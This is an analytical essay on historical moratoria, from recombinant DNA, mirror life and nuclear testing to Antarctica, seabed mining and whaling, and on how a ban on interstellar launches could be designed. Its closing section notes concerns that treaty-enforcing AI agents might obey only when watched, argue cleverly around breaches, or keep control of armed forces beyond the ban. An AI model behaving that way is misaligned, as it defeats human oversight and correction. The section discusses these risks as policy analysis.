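By 2022 the department had reviewed only three projects under the new system, partly because funding officials decided which proposals to send for review. In May 2024 the government published a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before it was due to start, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. His order also ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and paused such funding elsewhere until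 the new policy was ready. NIH had suspended dozens of studies by July, but the deadline passed in September without a new policy.

The first federal pause ended in rules, but the government paused the research again less than eight years later. Reviewers could judge whether a particular laboratory was safe enough, but scientists still disagreed about whether the knowledge was worth any risk of a pandemic. Suspicions that Covid-19 had come from a laboratory made compromise even harder.

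### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the resulting child can pass the changes on. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to use it to make children until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was broad consensus in society that the use was appropriate. The organisers did not call this a moratorium or specify who would decide when the conditions had been met.

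The Chinese researcher He Jiankui did not wait. Around the time of the second summit, in November 2018, he announced that he had edited the genomes of twin girls called Lulu and Nana (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). He had used CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA, to try to make the girls resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

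In March 2019, 18 scientists, ethicists and others called for an explicit moratorium in *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (Lander, Baylis and colleagues). Berg was one of them, 45 years after his letter. They wanted countries to promise voluntarily to allow no births of gene-edited children for a fixed period, and suggested that five years "might be appropriate", as quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Top CRISPR researchers want global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019). Each country could then decide for itself, provided that it met certain conditions. The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* explains that the ban would have covered implanting an edited embryo, but not laboratory research or treatments that change only a patient's own body.

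Critics quoted in BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* thought a moratorium would have made no difference to He, who had already acted in secret and against a clear scientific consensus. They were probably right about He, but their objection is weaker against promises by governments, which can close clinics and imprison people. The US and British science academies preferred to draw up standards through an international commission, and the World Health Organization (WHO) convened its own committee. Governments never jointly adopted the five-year period.

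On 27 May 2025, three organisations representing the gene and cell therapy field called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human genome editing. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) gives their reasons: the methods are not safe enough, existing treatments leave no compelling medical need, and the world lacks the regulation and ethical agreement needed to proceed. They also wanted governments to strengthen their laws, and institutions to deny funding, equipment and academic rewards to anyone who went ahead without approval.

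These organisations had less to lose than the Berg committee did. Their members mostly treat existing patients, and they worried that a scandal over edited babies would damage trust in the whole field. Their call is therefore weaker evidence that scientists will give up work they want to do, though that doesn't make their reasons bad.

Bruce Levine, one of the officials behind the call, warned of "irreversible consequences". A harmful edit could be irreversible for the child. Its effects on later generations are less certain, because a carrier might have no children or might use embryo screening to avoid passing it on. At worst, the edit would spread slowly, unlike an escaped bacterium. The first births could more plausibly close off later choices through custom, if parents came to feel that they had to edit their children because everyone else did.

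The moratorium may also last longer than ten years. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (November 2025) added a demand for safety data from several generations of monkeys or other primates. Macaques usually start to breed at about four years old, so it would take more than 12 years just to raise three generations to adulthood. The three organisations also wanted a compelling medical justification for editing. Better genetic tests and treatments could mean that there is none, even if editing becomes safe.

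They were responding to companies that wanted to make heritable editing acceptable. One was Origin Genomics, a New York startup that hopes to show that the benefits of repairing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks (Stein, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, September 2026). Laboratory methods had also improved (The Irish Times, *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions*, June 2026). In August, Smith and Hunt's *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026) repeated the call for a delay of at least ten years.

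The call has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out. Federal law is a stronger obstacle for American companies. Since 2015, Congress has used its annual spending laws to forbid the US drug regulator to consider applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The lack of edited babies in the United States therefore shouldn't be credited to scientists' restraint.

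### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands, but life consistently uses only one form of DNA and of the building blocks of proteins. A mirror organism, which nobody has made, would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued against creating one.

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that mirror bacteria might evade immune systems and natural predators. The bacteria could then spread like an invasive species and kill many people, animals and plants. Any countermeasures would protect only a few places, so the harm could be irreversible. Most of the scientists had been sceptical at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves.

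The scientists wanted a ban on research aimed at creating mirror organisms, a promise from funders not to pay for it, and limits on a few of the components needed for it. They did not want new restrictions on most research with mirror molecules, which may lead to longer-lasting drugs. They also rejected containment, the solution adopted at Asilomar, arguing that it would never be good enough because laboratories have accidents and somebody could later remove any safeguards built into the first bacteria.

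The proposed ban has no end date and would last unless "compelling evidence" showed that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous. Scientists could look for some of this evidence without making an organism, for example by studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules.

The warning quickly won official support. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) report in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* that a German government advisory committee endorsed the warning's main findings. WHO repeats the warning in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) and sees few likely benefits. In *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board recommends a global forum to define red lines. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) advise the United States in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* to commit clearly to not developing mirror life,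 even if it suspects others of doing so.

These are mostly recommendations, and the red lines are hard to draw. A ban on only the finished organism would leave almost all of the work lawful, but a ban that starts too early could block useful medicines. WHO notes that some scientists would stop at the mirror version of the ribosome, the machinery that makes a cell's proteins, but others have not agreed. Cuéllar and colleagues warn that some scientists may want to protect their own research, and the paper calls for outsiders to help draw the lines.

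*Mirror Life*, an essay on a science blog, presents the case against a ban. It points out that people also predicted disaster from recombinant DNA and genetically modified crops, but got the benefits without the disasters. However, this history doesn't show whether the dangers were never real or precautions averted them. The objection is also strongest against a ban on all mirror research, which the 38 scientists did not propose.

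Less than two years after the original warning, some supporters had dropped the condition under which the ban could end. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), a newsletter from groups that work on biological risks, quotes a joint statement by an American and a Chinese arms-control organisation that such organisms "should never be created". This may well be the right policy for mirror bacteria, but a pause on something more valuable could become permanent in the same way.

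### Why some pauses ended in rules

| | Recombinant DNA (1974) | Gain-of-function (2014) | Heritable editing (2019 and 2025) | Mirror life (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | Eleven scientists, for the US National Academy of Sciences | Scientists; the White House imposed it | 18 scientists, ethicists and others; later three professional and industry bodies | 38 scientists |
| What did they want to stop? | Two types of experiment | New US funding for some work on three kinds of virus | Births from edited embryos, eggs or sperm | Making mirror organisms and certain components |
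| What harm did they fear? | Altered bacteria spreading | A pandemic | Harmful changes that children inherit | Deadly infections in many species |
| For how long? | Until scientists understood or could contain the hazards | Until the review ended | About five years; later ten | Until evidence shows it isn't extraordinarily dangerous |
| Who complied? | Apparently everyone | Laboratories with US funding | Most scientists, though companies are preparing to proceed | Apparently everyone |
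| What ended it? | Asilomar, then NIH's guidelines | A new review system | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |

In the two pauses that ended, NIH and its parent department could write rules and enforce them by withholding grants, so they did not need a new law or the agreement of every country. Nobody has comparable power over heritable editing, because a private clinic can fund its own work and move abroad.

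The scientists affected also wanted to get back to work, which gave them a reason to accept inconvenient rules and help design safer bacteria instead of arguing indefinitely. Hardly anyone is eager to make mirror bacteria, so there is little pressure to define what would count as compelling evidence.

The conditions for ending a pause also matter. The 2015 summit statement made "broad societal consensus" a condition for heritable editing, but nobody can certify consensus the way an official can check that a laboratory has an airlock or that a review is complete. People who oppose heritable editing on principle also have no reason to help bring that consensus about.

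### Whether it helps that few laboratories are capable

Only a small number of laboratories could do advanced recombinant DNA work in 1974, and many of their leaders knew one another. The flu researchers who paused their work in 2012 were also a small group. By 2018, however, a great many laboratories could edit embryos with CRISPR, and one scientist's defection was enough to break the moratorium.

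Because of the unilateralist's curse, a pause could be much harder to maintain when many laboratories are able to break it. If each laboratory has an independent 1% chance of breaking the pause, the chance that at least one does is 18% with 20 laboratories and over 99% with 500.

The chance that a scientist will break a moratorium depends on what they stand to lose and gain. A laboratory that broke the 1974 pause could have lost its grants and its reputation for a lead of a few months. He Jiankui, by contrast, raised much of his own money and seems to have expected acclaim. A small research community also doesn't guarantee that anyone will raise the alarm. Several American scientists knew of He's plans, and none made them public.

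Mirror life is a poor test of either explanation, because no laboratory can yet break the ban. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the necessary advances are 10 to 30 years away. Cuéllar and colleagues estimate that a serious attempt to speed them up would cost $500 million to $1 billion, which few organisations could spend without attracting attention. The work that has stopped was modest. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found two American grants from 2019, worth nearly $4 million in total, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several US funders have since ruled out such projects.

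Being first to make a mirror bacterium offers little gain, since the bacterium could kill its makers and its likely uses have safer substitutes. Like mirror bacteria, self-replicating probes might at first be within reach of only a few parties. But a party that broke a moratorium on launching probes could gain a galaxy, and no funding agency could force it to give that up.

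## Moratoria between states

A pause between states depends on each government's willingness to keep it. States have tried pauses on nuclear tests, territorial claims and mining in Antarctica, mining on the deep seabed, and commercial whaling. For each, we can ask why states stopped, what they stopped and for how long, how they checked on one another, who broke the pause and how it ended.

### Nuclear tests

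In 1958 only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons. All three tested them above ground, and people were increasingly afraid of the radioactive fallout, which nobody could remove once it had spread. That summer, scientists from both sides of the Cold War concluded in Geneva that a network of monitoring stations could detect most secret tests. President Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year once talks on a treaty began. The talks opened on 31 October, and after two more Soviet tests in early November, all three countries stopped.

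The pause in nuclear testing covered every kind of explosion, but it rested only on separate promises that no inspectors checked. Eisenhower extended the American promise to the end of 1959 and then let it lapse. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, he declared the United States free to test again but promised to give notice first, and he said that weapons research would continue in the meantime. The United States refrained from testing for the next 20 months without any commitment to do so.

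Monitoring was the main obstacle to a treaty. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so Western governments wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union accepted such visits in principle in June 1957 but refused to say how many it would allow. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* attributes this reluctance to a fear that inspectors would discover how far Soviet leaders had exaggerated their stock of usable weapons.

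On 31 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so the next day. That October it exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever. Such a test series takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been getting ready while the diplomats were still negotiating. The United States resumed two weeks after the Soviet Union, but the National Security Archive (2003) describes pressure for testing on both sides, including from Americans who wanted small battlefield weapons. The moratorium might therefore have failed even if the Soviet Union had held back.

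The new tests spread more fallout, and Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* says public alarm forced governments to negotiate seriously. On 5 August 1963 the three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allows them underground. Each country could detect the banned tests from outside the others' territory, so they no longer had to agree on inspections. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. A treaty banning all tests opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force.

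A moratorium on space probes could fail in the same way if it banned launches but let everyone keep building launchers. The party that had prepared most thoroughly would gain the most by defecting.

### How Article IV suspends claims to Antarctica

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. Arctic Portal's *International Agreements* notes that some of the claims overlap, that other countries recognise none of them, and that the United States and Russia each maintain a "basis of claim", meaning grounds for making a claim later.

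These positions were dangerous because, under international law, a country can strengthen its title to territory by governing it openly and can weaken its title by failing to object when another country does so. Every new base therefore threatened rival claimants, and ignoring it was risky. In 1952 Argentine forces fired machine guns over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay, on the Antarctic Peninsula.

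Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959, and it took effect in 1961. They wanted to keep the continent peaceful and open to scientists. Under Article IV, as published in the United Nations Treaty Series (1961), four things are true while the treaty is in force:

- A country that joins does not give up any claim it has already made.
- It does not give up or weaken any basis it may have for a claim, such as its explorers' discoveries.
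- It does not change its position on whether other countries' claims are valid.
- Nothing that anyone does can be a basis for "asserting, supporting or denying" a claim, and nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

The first three provisions make it safe to join, because no one can treat a signature as a concession. Under the fourth, a state can also do nothing without weakening its claim, so if Britain builds a base on land that Argentina also claims, Argentina does not have to build one next door to protect its position. The United States has run a station at the South Pole, where most of the claims meet, since 1957. Its work there since 1961 has given it no title, and the claimants have lost nothing by leaving it alone. Even when Argentina and Britain fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982, both stayed in the treaty and kept the war out of Antarctica.

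The Antarctic Treaty has no end date. Since 1991, any consultative party (a country with full voting rights) could have demanded a conference to review it, but none has. Consultative parties may inspect one another's stations, and all areas must be open to inspection "at all times" (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2020). The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to this while they were deadlocked over inspections for a nuclear test ban. They presumably found inspectors much easier to accept in Antarctica, where neither kept any weapons, than at military sites at home.

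Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty suspends the legal dispute over territory more completely than the practical one. In 1977 Argentina flew a pregnant woman to its Esperanza base, where her son became the first person known to have been born in Antarctica. Under the treaty, his birth did not strengthen Argentina's territorial claim. But if the treaty ever collapsed, a country with runways and resident families would be in a stronger position than one with only legal arguments.

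The arrangement also relies on no party destroying the disputed territory. An Antarctic base occupies a little land and its owner can remove it, so the rival claims remain worth having. If a self-replicating probe turned an asteroid belt into copies of itself, a similar clause would preserve the other parties' claims, but those claims would be worthless because the asteroids would no longer exist.

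### Antarctic mining and the year 2048

The Antarctic Treaty does not mention mining. In 1977 the consultative parties urged restraint while they worked out rules, and in 1988 they finished a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. Australia and France refused to ratify it the following year. In 1991 the parties instead adopted the Madrid Protocol, which indefinitely bans all mineral activity except scientific research.

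People often say that this ban expires in 2048, but it does not. From that year, which is 50 years after the protocol took effect, any consultative party can demand a review conference. Lifting the ban would then require all of the following:

1. A majority of the parties must vote for the change, including three quarters of the 26 countries that were consultative parties in 1991.
2. Three quarters of the consultative parties must ratify it, including every one of those 26.
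3. The change must include binding rules for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions.

Any of the 26 countries can block an end to the mining ban by refusing to ratify it. If the conference adopts the change but it hasn't taken effect within three years, any party may give notice and leave the protocol two years later. One country's refusal could therefore keep the ban in force but lead the countries that most wanted to mine to leave. A country can't leave this way just because it lost the vote, since the conference can adopt the change only if at least 20 of the 26 vote for it.

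### Seabed mining

Potato-sized nodules rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese lie on the deep ocean floor, especially in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone between Hawaii and Mexico. They grow by only a few millimetres in a million years. Animals live on them, so removing the nodules destroys habitat that cannot regrow on any timescale that matters to humans.

The first moratorium was more about fairness than wildlife. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly declared that states and companies must not exploit the seabed beyond national jurisdiction until an international regime existed, and that nobody would recognise claims to it. The stated purpose was to benefit humanity as a whole, with special regard for developing countries. The UN's record gives the vote on the resolution, *Question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes of the sea-bed* (1969), as 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions.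 The United States and the Soviet Union both voted against it. The resolution was not binding and nobody monitored compliance, but nobody could yet mine the deep seabed profitably.

A year later the UN General Assembly (1970) recognised that the existing law of the high seas had no substantive rules for seabed mining. Governments filled this gap with the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which makes the international seabed the common heritage of humankind. Pecoraro and Shah (2026) explain that industrialised countries rejected parts of the convention and adopted their own rules for recognising one another's mining rights. The convention took effect only in 1994, along with an agreement that gave these countries better terms by greatly weakening the provisions meant to help developing countries take part.

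The convention created the International Seabed Authority (ISA), so the condition for ending the 1969 pause has arguably been met since 1994, but mining has not started. The Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean* (2026) reports that the ISA has issued exploration contracts but authorised no mining, and that negotiations on the rules will continue into 2027. To prevent this kind of delay, the 1994 agreement lets a government demand that the ISA finish its rules within two years, after which the ISA must consider applications even without them. Nauru made this demand in 2021. The deadline passed in July 2023 with no rules, and members have disagreed since then about what the ISA must do if a company applies.

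Support for a deliberate pause in deep-seabed mining has grown. By the end of July 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026), 46 countries wanted a moratorium or precautionary pause until scientists knew more about the likely damage. But many contractors were spending much less on exploration than they had planned, and blamed the lack of mining rules. Contractors pay for much of the research on the deep seabed, so a pause meant to allow time for research could also reduce how much of it gets done.

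The United States never joined the convention. A 1980 law allows its National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to license American companies to mine in international waters. President Trump ordered a faster approach in April 2025, and in January 2026 NOAA revised its rules to combine its review of licences and permits. As of July 2026, NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining* listed only two exploration licences, both from 1984, and no commercial mining permits.

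The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, is furthest along. In March 2026 its American subsidiary filed a combined application to explore and mine part of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone (NOAA, *Deep Seabed Mining*, 2026). In a letter about the subsidiary's separate application for an exploration licence, NOAA (2026) said it had certified the company as eligible in May. Conservation groups sued over that decision and complained that NOAA had kept the relevant studies from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). On 9 November, the company said it expected a decision on its licence and permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

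Other companies have followed. Mongabay's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026) found that the areas companies have sought or obtained from the United States in the zone are about half as large as those the international community has designated for mining there. Some of the US claim areas overlap with areas the ISA has already contracted out or reserved to benefit developing countries.

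The ISA's secretary-general says that unilateral mining would violate international law. The American delegation told the July meeting that its government had not approved any applications. ISA members could not even agree to ask an international tribunal for its opinion. Greenpeace complained at the same meeting that The Metals Company had applied to the United States using data that two of its subsidiaries gathered under ISA contracts, which would mean that exploration under the international system helped the company prepare to leave it.

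On 19 November the US government also auctioned its first two deep-sea mining leases, in US waters near American Samoa, where the ISA has no authority. Wieffering (2026), in *Trump administration auctions deep-sea mining leases near American Samoa in first sale*, reports that one company bought both for the minimum price of $3 million each. The company needs further approval before it can mine, and no company has begun commercial deep-sea mining anywhere.

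### Commercial whaling

The ban on commercial whaling was meant to be temporary but has never ended. The International Whaling Commission, which governments set up in 1946, had repeatedly allowed whalers to kill too many whales. In July 1982 its members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Supporters argued that nobody knew enough about whale numbers to set safe limits. The ban did not cover subsistence hunting by indigenous peoples or killing whales for research.

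The commission promised to assess the effects by 1990 and to consider setting new limits. Its scientists did much of what it had asked, designing a cautious formula for setting catch limits despite uncertain data, and the commission accepted the formula in 1994. But members wanted an inspection system in place before they would use it. They never agreed on one, and talks broke down in 2006. They had reason to worry about inspection, since Soviet fleets had concealed well over 100,000 kills in earlier decades.

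By then, many members opposed killing whales for profit even if the species could withstand it. In 2018 a majority declared that commercial whaling was no longer necessary. One could see this as successful deliberation, because the pause gave people time to change their minds about whales. Whaling countries saw it as a broken promise, because they had expected a debate about whale numbers, and more data could not satisfy members who objected to the killing itself.

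The voting rule also favours whatever is already in place. Changing the catch limits takes three quarters of the votes, and the ban's supporters narrowly reached that in 1982, with 78%. Just over a quarter of the votes is now enough to keep the ban.

Members of the International Whaling Commission that objected in time were not bound by its moratorium on commercial whaling, and Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union did so. Peru later withdrew its objection, as did Japan after the United States threatened its access to American fishing waters. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the commission in 1992, returned ten years later with a reservation to the moratorium, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006. Japan hunted under an exemption for research from 1987, although the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that its main Antarctic programme did not qualify. After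 the commission rejected a Japanese plan to allow some commercial whaling, Japan left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial hunting the next day. It has stopped whaling in the Antarctic and now hunts only in its own waters.

These exits probably helped the ban last, because the countries that objected most could leave without overturning it for everyone. Allowing exits would not work for a ban on self-replicating probes, because a single country that opted out could settle a galaxy.

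### Which pauses ended, and how

| Pause | Stated term | Who checked? | Who defected? | How did it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests (1958) | One year, later extended | No inspectors | The Soviet Union, then the United States | By defection; a partial treaty followed |
| Antarctic claims (1961) | None | Other parties, through inspections | Nobody | It hasn't |
| Antarctic mining (1977) | Until the parties agreed on rules | Other parties, through inspections | Nobody | By agreement on a stricter ban |
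| Seabed mining (1969) | Until an international regime existed | Nobody at first; later the ISA | Nobody yet, though the United States may permit mining | Formally in 1994, arguably; mining has not begun |
| Commercial whaling (1986) | Review by 1990 | Mainly national governments | Norway, Iceland and Japan resumed, by legal routes | It hasn't, for the members it binds |

In these cases, states never agreed on rules and then resumed what they had stopped, as biologists did with recombinant DNA. States gave up the least in the pauses that lasted longest. Ice and distance made Antarctic minerals unprofitable, cheaper substitutes had replaced whale oil, and even in 2026 only one company bid for the American seabed leases. Nuclear tests mattered far more to the governments that had paused them, and that pause lasted less than three years. Countries able to launch probes might behave more like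 the nuclear powers than like the claimants in Antarctica.

### How much famous cases can prove

These cases are well known partly because they were dramatic or long-lasting. The list probably contains too few pauses that collapsed within weeks or ended quietly on schedule, because those would have left little trace.

Antarctica shows that rivals can suspend a territorial dispute for more than sixty years, and whaling shows that a promised review can fail to end a ban. But five cases are weak evidence of how often such things happen. If a third of all pauses between states ended with agreed rules and a return to the activity, a random sample of five would include no such pause about 13% of the time, or (2/3)⁵. These five were not chosen at random, and they are not independent, because the same few powerful governments took part in most of them.

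In 1999 several European Union governments said they would block approvals of new genetically modified crops until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing them. The EU adopted the rules in 2003 and approved a modified sweetcorn the following year. The EU could make laws that bound its members, and the United States, Canada and Argentina had challenged the delay at the World Trade Organization. Countries that agreed not to launch probes might have neither a common lawmaker nor an outside court to push them towards a decision.

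## How a temporary ban could be written, enforced and ended

Countries that paused interstellar launches might have no common lawmaker to end the pause, so their agreement would have to include terms for ending it. They would also have to decide which acts to ban, when the ban should start and how to detect breaches.

### Which acts to ban

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill lists several things countries could restrict, from the number of objects in orbit to the use of resources elsewhere in the solar system or beyond it. He suggests that any new space law or treaty include a clause allowing travel beyond the solar system only by international agreement. He expects little resistance, since hardly anyone in government thinks such travel is near.

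A ban on interstellar travel alone would let one party collect most of the sun's energy while the ban lasted, then leave before anyone else when it ended. Drafters could also cap how much solar energy each party collects. A cap of ten times humanity's present energy use would give each party room for over a century of growth at 2% a year, while limiting it to less than a trillionth of the sun's output.

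Whoever writes the ban would probably want to exempt scientific probes. Five spacecraft, including the two Voyagers, are already leaving the solar system, and a ban with no exemption would forbid their successors. MacAskill suggests allowing trips verified to be for science and not for acquiring resources. But purposes are hard to verify. A spacecraft that built a radio telescope at its destination would be doing science, but it would also be a working factory. Inspectors could more easily check a probe's abilities, such as whether it can slow down or copy itself.

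### When the ban should start

A ban could start on a fixed date or when some condition is met. MacAskill's examples of conditions are the start of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, and the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments might accept a conditional ban more readily, because it restricts no one at first and they don't yet know whom it will restrict later.

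The 1% condition would need a careful definition. The space economy is already above half of 1% if satellite television and navigation are counted, although very little of this activity uses anything found in space. Growth could also be too fast for the condition to give much warning. If off-world industry were 0.01% of Earth's economy and doubled every year, it would reach 1% in less than seven years. If it doubled every month, diplomats would have less than seven months to set up inspections.

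A single launch doesn't require a large space economy, either, so the ban would be better started when someone begins to build a suitable launcher. Alternatively, experts could decide when a ban starts. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* describes a treaty under which countries would pause AI development once their AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. Such a treaty could respond to dangers its drafters hadn't foreseen, but governments could pressure the institutes they fund.

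### What inspectors would have to watch

A fast launch would be hard to hide because it would take so much energy, but a slow one would take far less. By Armstrong and Sandberg's rocket equation, a 30-gram replicator that travelled at 1% of the speed of light would need only about four grams of braking fuel. If its engine weighed almost nothing, launching the replicator would take about 85,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly what eight American homes use in a year. Nobody could detect that by watching power stations. But the replicator would need more than 400 years to reach even the nearest star, so other people could overtake it if they learned of the launch and knew where it was going.

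Inspectors could look for fast launches by monitoring energy, but to prevent slow ones they would have to control the replicators. These might be very small, and companies would have good reasons to want them for mining asteroids.

Limits on AI are easier to verify, at least for now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that relies on tracking computer chips. The most advanced AI systems need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which few companies can make. Under the treaty, anyone with more than 16 of a leading type of chip, worth about $500,000 in total, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Nobody has built a replicator, so it is unknown whether one would depend on an equally scarce component.

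### How the ban should end

MacAskill recommends "explicitly temporary commitments". Every major new law or institution would have a reauthorization clause and would lapse after perhaps 20 years unless people adopted it again. He thinks this especially suits questions that people aren't yet wise enough to answer, including how to use space and what rights to give AI systems.

In 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, so every constitution and law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". He chose 19 because mortality tables suggested that half the adults alive at any time would be dead 19 years later. He thought the power to repeal a law was not enough, because factions, bribery and procedural obstacles could stop people from using it. Madison replied that if laws kept lapsing, property rights could lapse with them, and a country might be left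 without a government.

Jefferson's objection to relying on repeal applies well to moratoria, as the whaling ban shows. But his time limit for laws depends on how long people live. If people died only in accidents, the same calculation could let a law last for more than a thousand years.

MacAskill's example of success is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members made interim agreements in 1964, began negotiating permanent ones in 1969 and brought those into force in 1973. He says the temporary terms helped to persuade other countries to join the United States. Those countries had reason to want a second negotiation, since an American company held most of the votes at first. Intelsat is evidence that a promise to renegotiate can work. But the interim agreements stayed in force until the new ones replaced them, so it isn't evidence that countries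 will renew an agreement before it lapses.

Reauthorization can also become routine. An American national emergency lapses each year unless the president renews it, and for more than four decades presidents have renewed the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Congress, by contrast, let a ten-year ban on some assault weapons lapse in 2004.

MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation, since AI might fit centuries of thought into a few years. Suppose a ban lasts until the world has done 20 years' worth of computation at today's rate. If the world did twice as much each year as the year before, the ban would end in its fifth year. A party could end the ban early by running computers on pointless tasks, so the drafters would need a way to count only the computation that went into deliberation.

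A fixed end date doesn't depend on whether people are ready. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined eight international agreements, mostly on weapons and the environment, and found that none specified conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. Drafters of a moratorium on launches would have little to copy, and each of the obvious rules for ending one has a serious weakness.

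A fixed end date is the easiest rule to check and has the most precedents, but it could start a race. If everyone knew the ban would end on 1 January 2075, every party would want a launcher ready by 31 December 2074. Finke expects AI developers to prepare for the end of a treaty in the same way.

Requiring consensus to end the ban would avoid an arbitrary end date but could give a minority control. If ending the ban takes 20 votes out of 30, any 11 countries can keep it forever, which is one of Hanson's fears about a long reflection. A reauthorization clause doesn't necessarily solve this, because if renewing the ban takes 20 votes, any 11 countries can end it. A simple majority rule would prevent a minority from deciding either way, but 16 countries could then allow interstellar settlement against the wishes of the other 14.

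The parties could also keep the ban until new evidence and arguments stopped changing people's minds, since more deliberation would then seem pointless. But people might stop changing their minds because they had become dogmatic or had altered themselves to be immune to argument. Or they might never stop. If 2% of the population switched in each direction every year, a poll would show no change in total support even though millions of people were reconsidering.

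Finally, the parties could agree in advance on how to divide the stars if deliberation failed. This would guarantee an ending that didn't depend on who launched fastest, but it would also influence the deliberation. If the fallback gave one country half the stars, that country would probably refuse any agreement that gave it less. People who thought nobody should own the stars would have to accept a division before they had made their case. A fallback would therefore work best if it supplemented a fixed date and every party somewhat disliked its terms.

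### How AI could enforce the ban, and outlast it

If inspectors found that a party was about to launch, someone would have to stop it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a treaty on superintelligent AI would probably need little forcible enforcement, because no state would want to build such a system if it could trust the others not to. Verification could provide that trust. The argument is weaker for probes, because a party might want a galaxy even if it knew nobody else was trying to take one.

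AI could make enforcement much stronger. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes how two countries might uphold a treaty indefinitely by aligning all their military and police AI systems with it. Each country would need to understand the other's systems well enough to confirm their goals. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes a more modest version, in which AI agents obey their government unless an order would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would find and interpret the relevant provisions, estimate the chance of a breach, and refuse if that chance was too high.

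People who want to stay fear that someone will launch early, while people who want to leave fear that the ban will never end. A government in 2050 can't guarantee what its successors will do in 2075, but it might be able to build a system that blocks every launch until 2075 and then rejects any order to block a lawful one. Such a system could make a temporary ban believable to both sides.

However, the promise is credible only if the parties can't change the system whenever they like, which also keeps them from correcting its mistakes. Backup copies would help preserve an AI-enforced constitution, but they would complicate a temporary ban, because people would have to find and disable every copy before they could be sure the ban had ended. Even if launches resumed on time after decades, the system might still control the armed forces, and could do so indefinitely.

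*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". A country that could bind itself to a treaty could also bind itself to carry out a threat. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that AI agents used to enforce a treaty may obey it only when they think someone is watching, or may justify a breach so cleverly that human lawyers can't find the flaw. It concludes that the AI agents of 2025 were still too unreliable for this role.

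A safer enforcer would control only launchers and would shut down unless the parties regularly renewed their permission. This would make the promise less firm, because the parties could withhold permission to break the ban. But a temporary ban that fails is sometimes better than an enforcer nobody can remove.

### Proposed halts on advanced AI

People who want to halt the development of advanced AI have already faced some of these choices. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 70,000 people have signed the statement. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names the political strategist Steve Bannon among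 the signatories.

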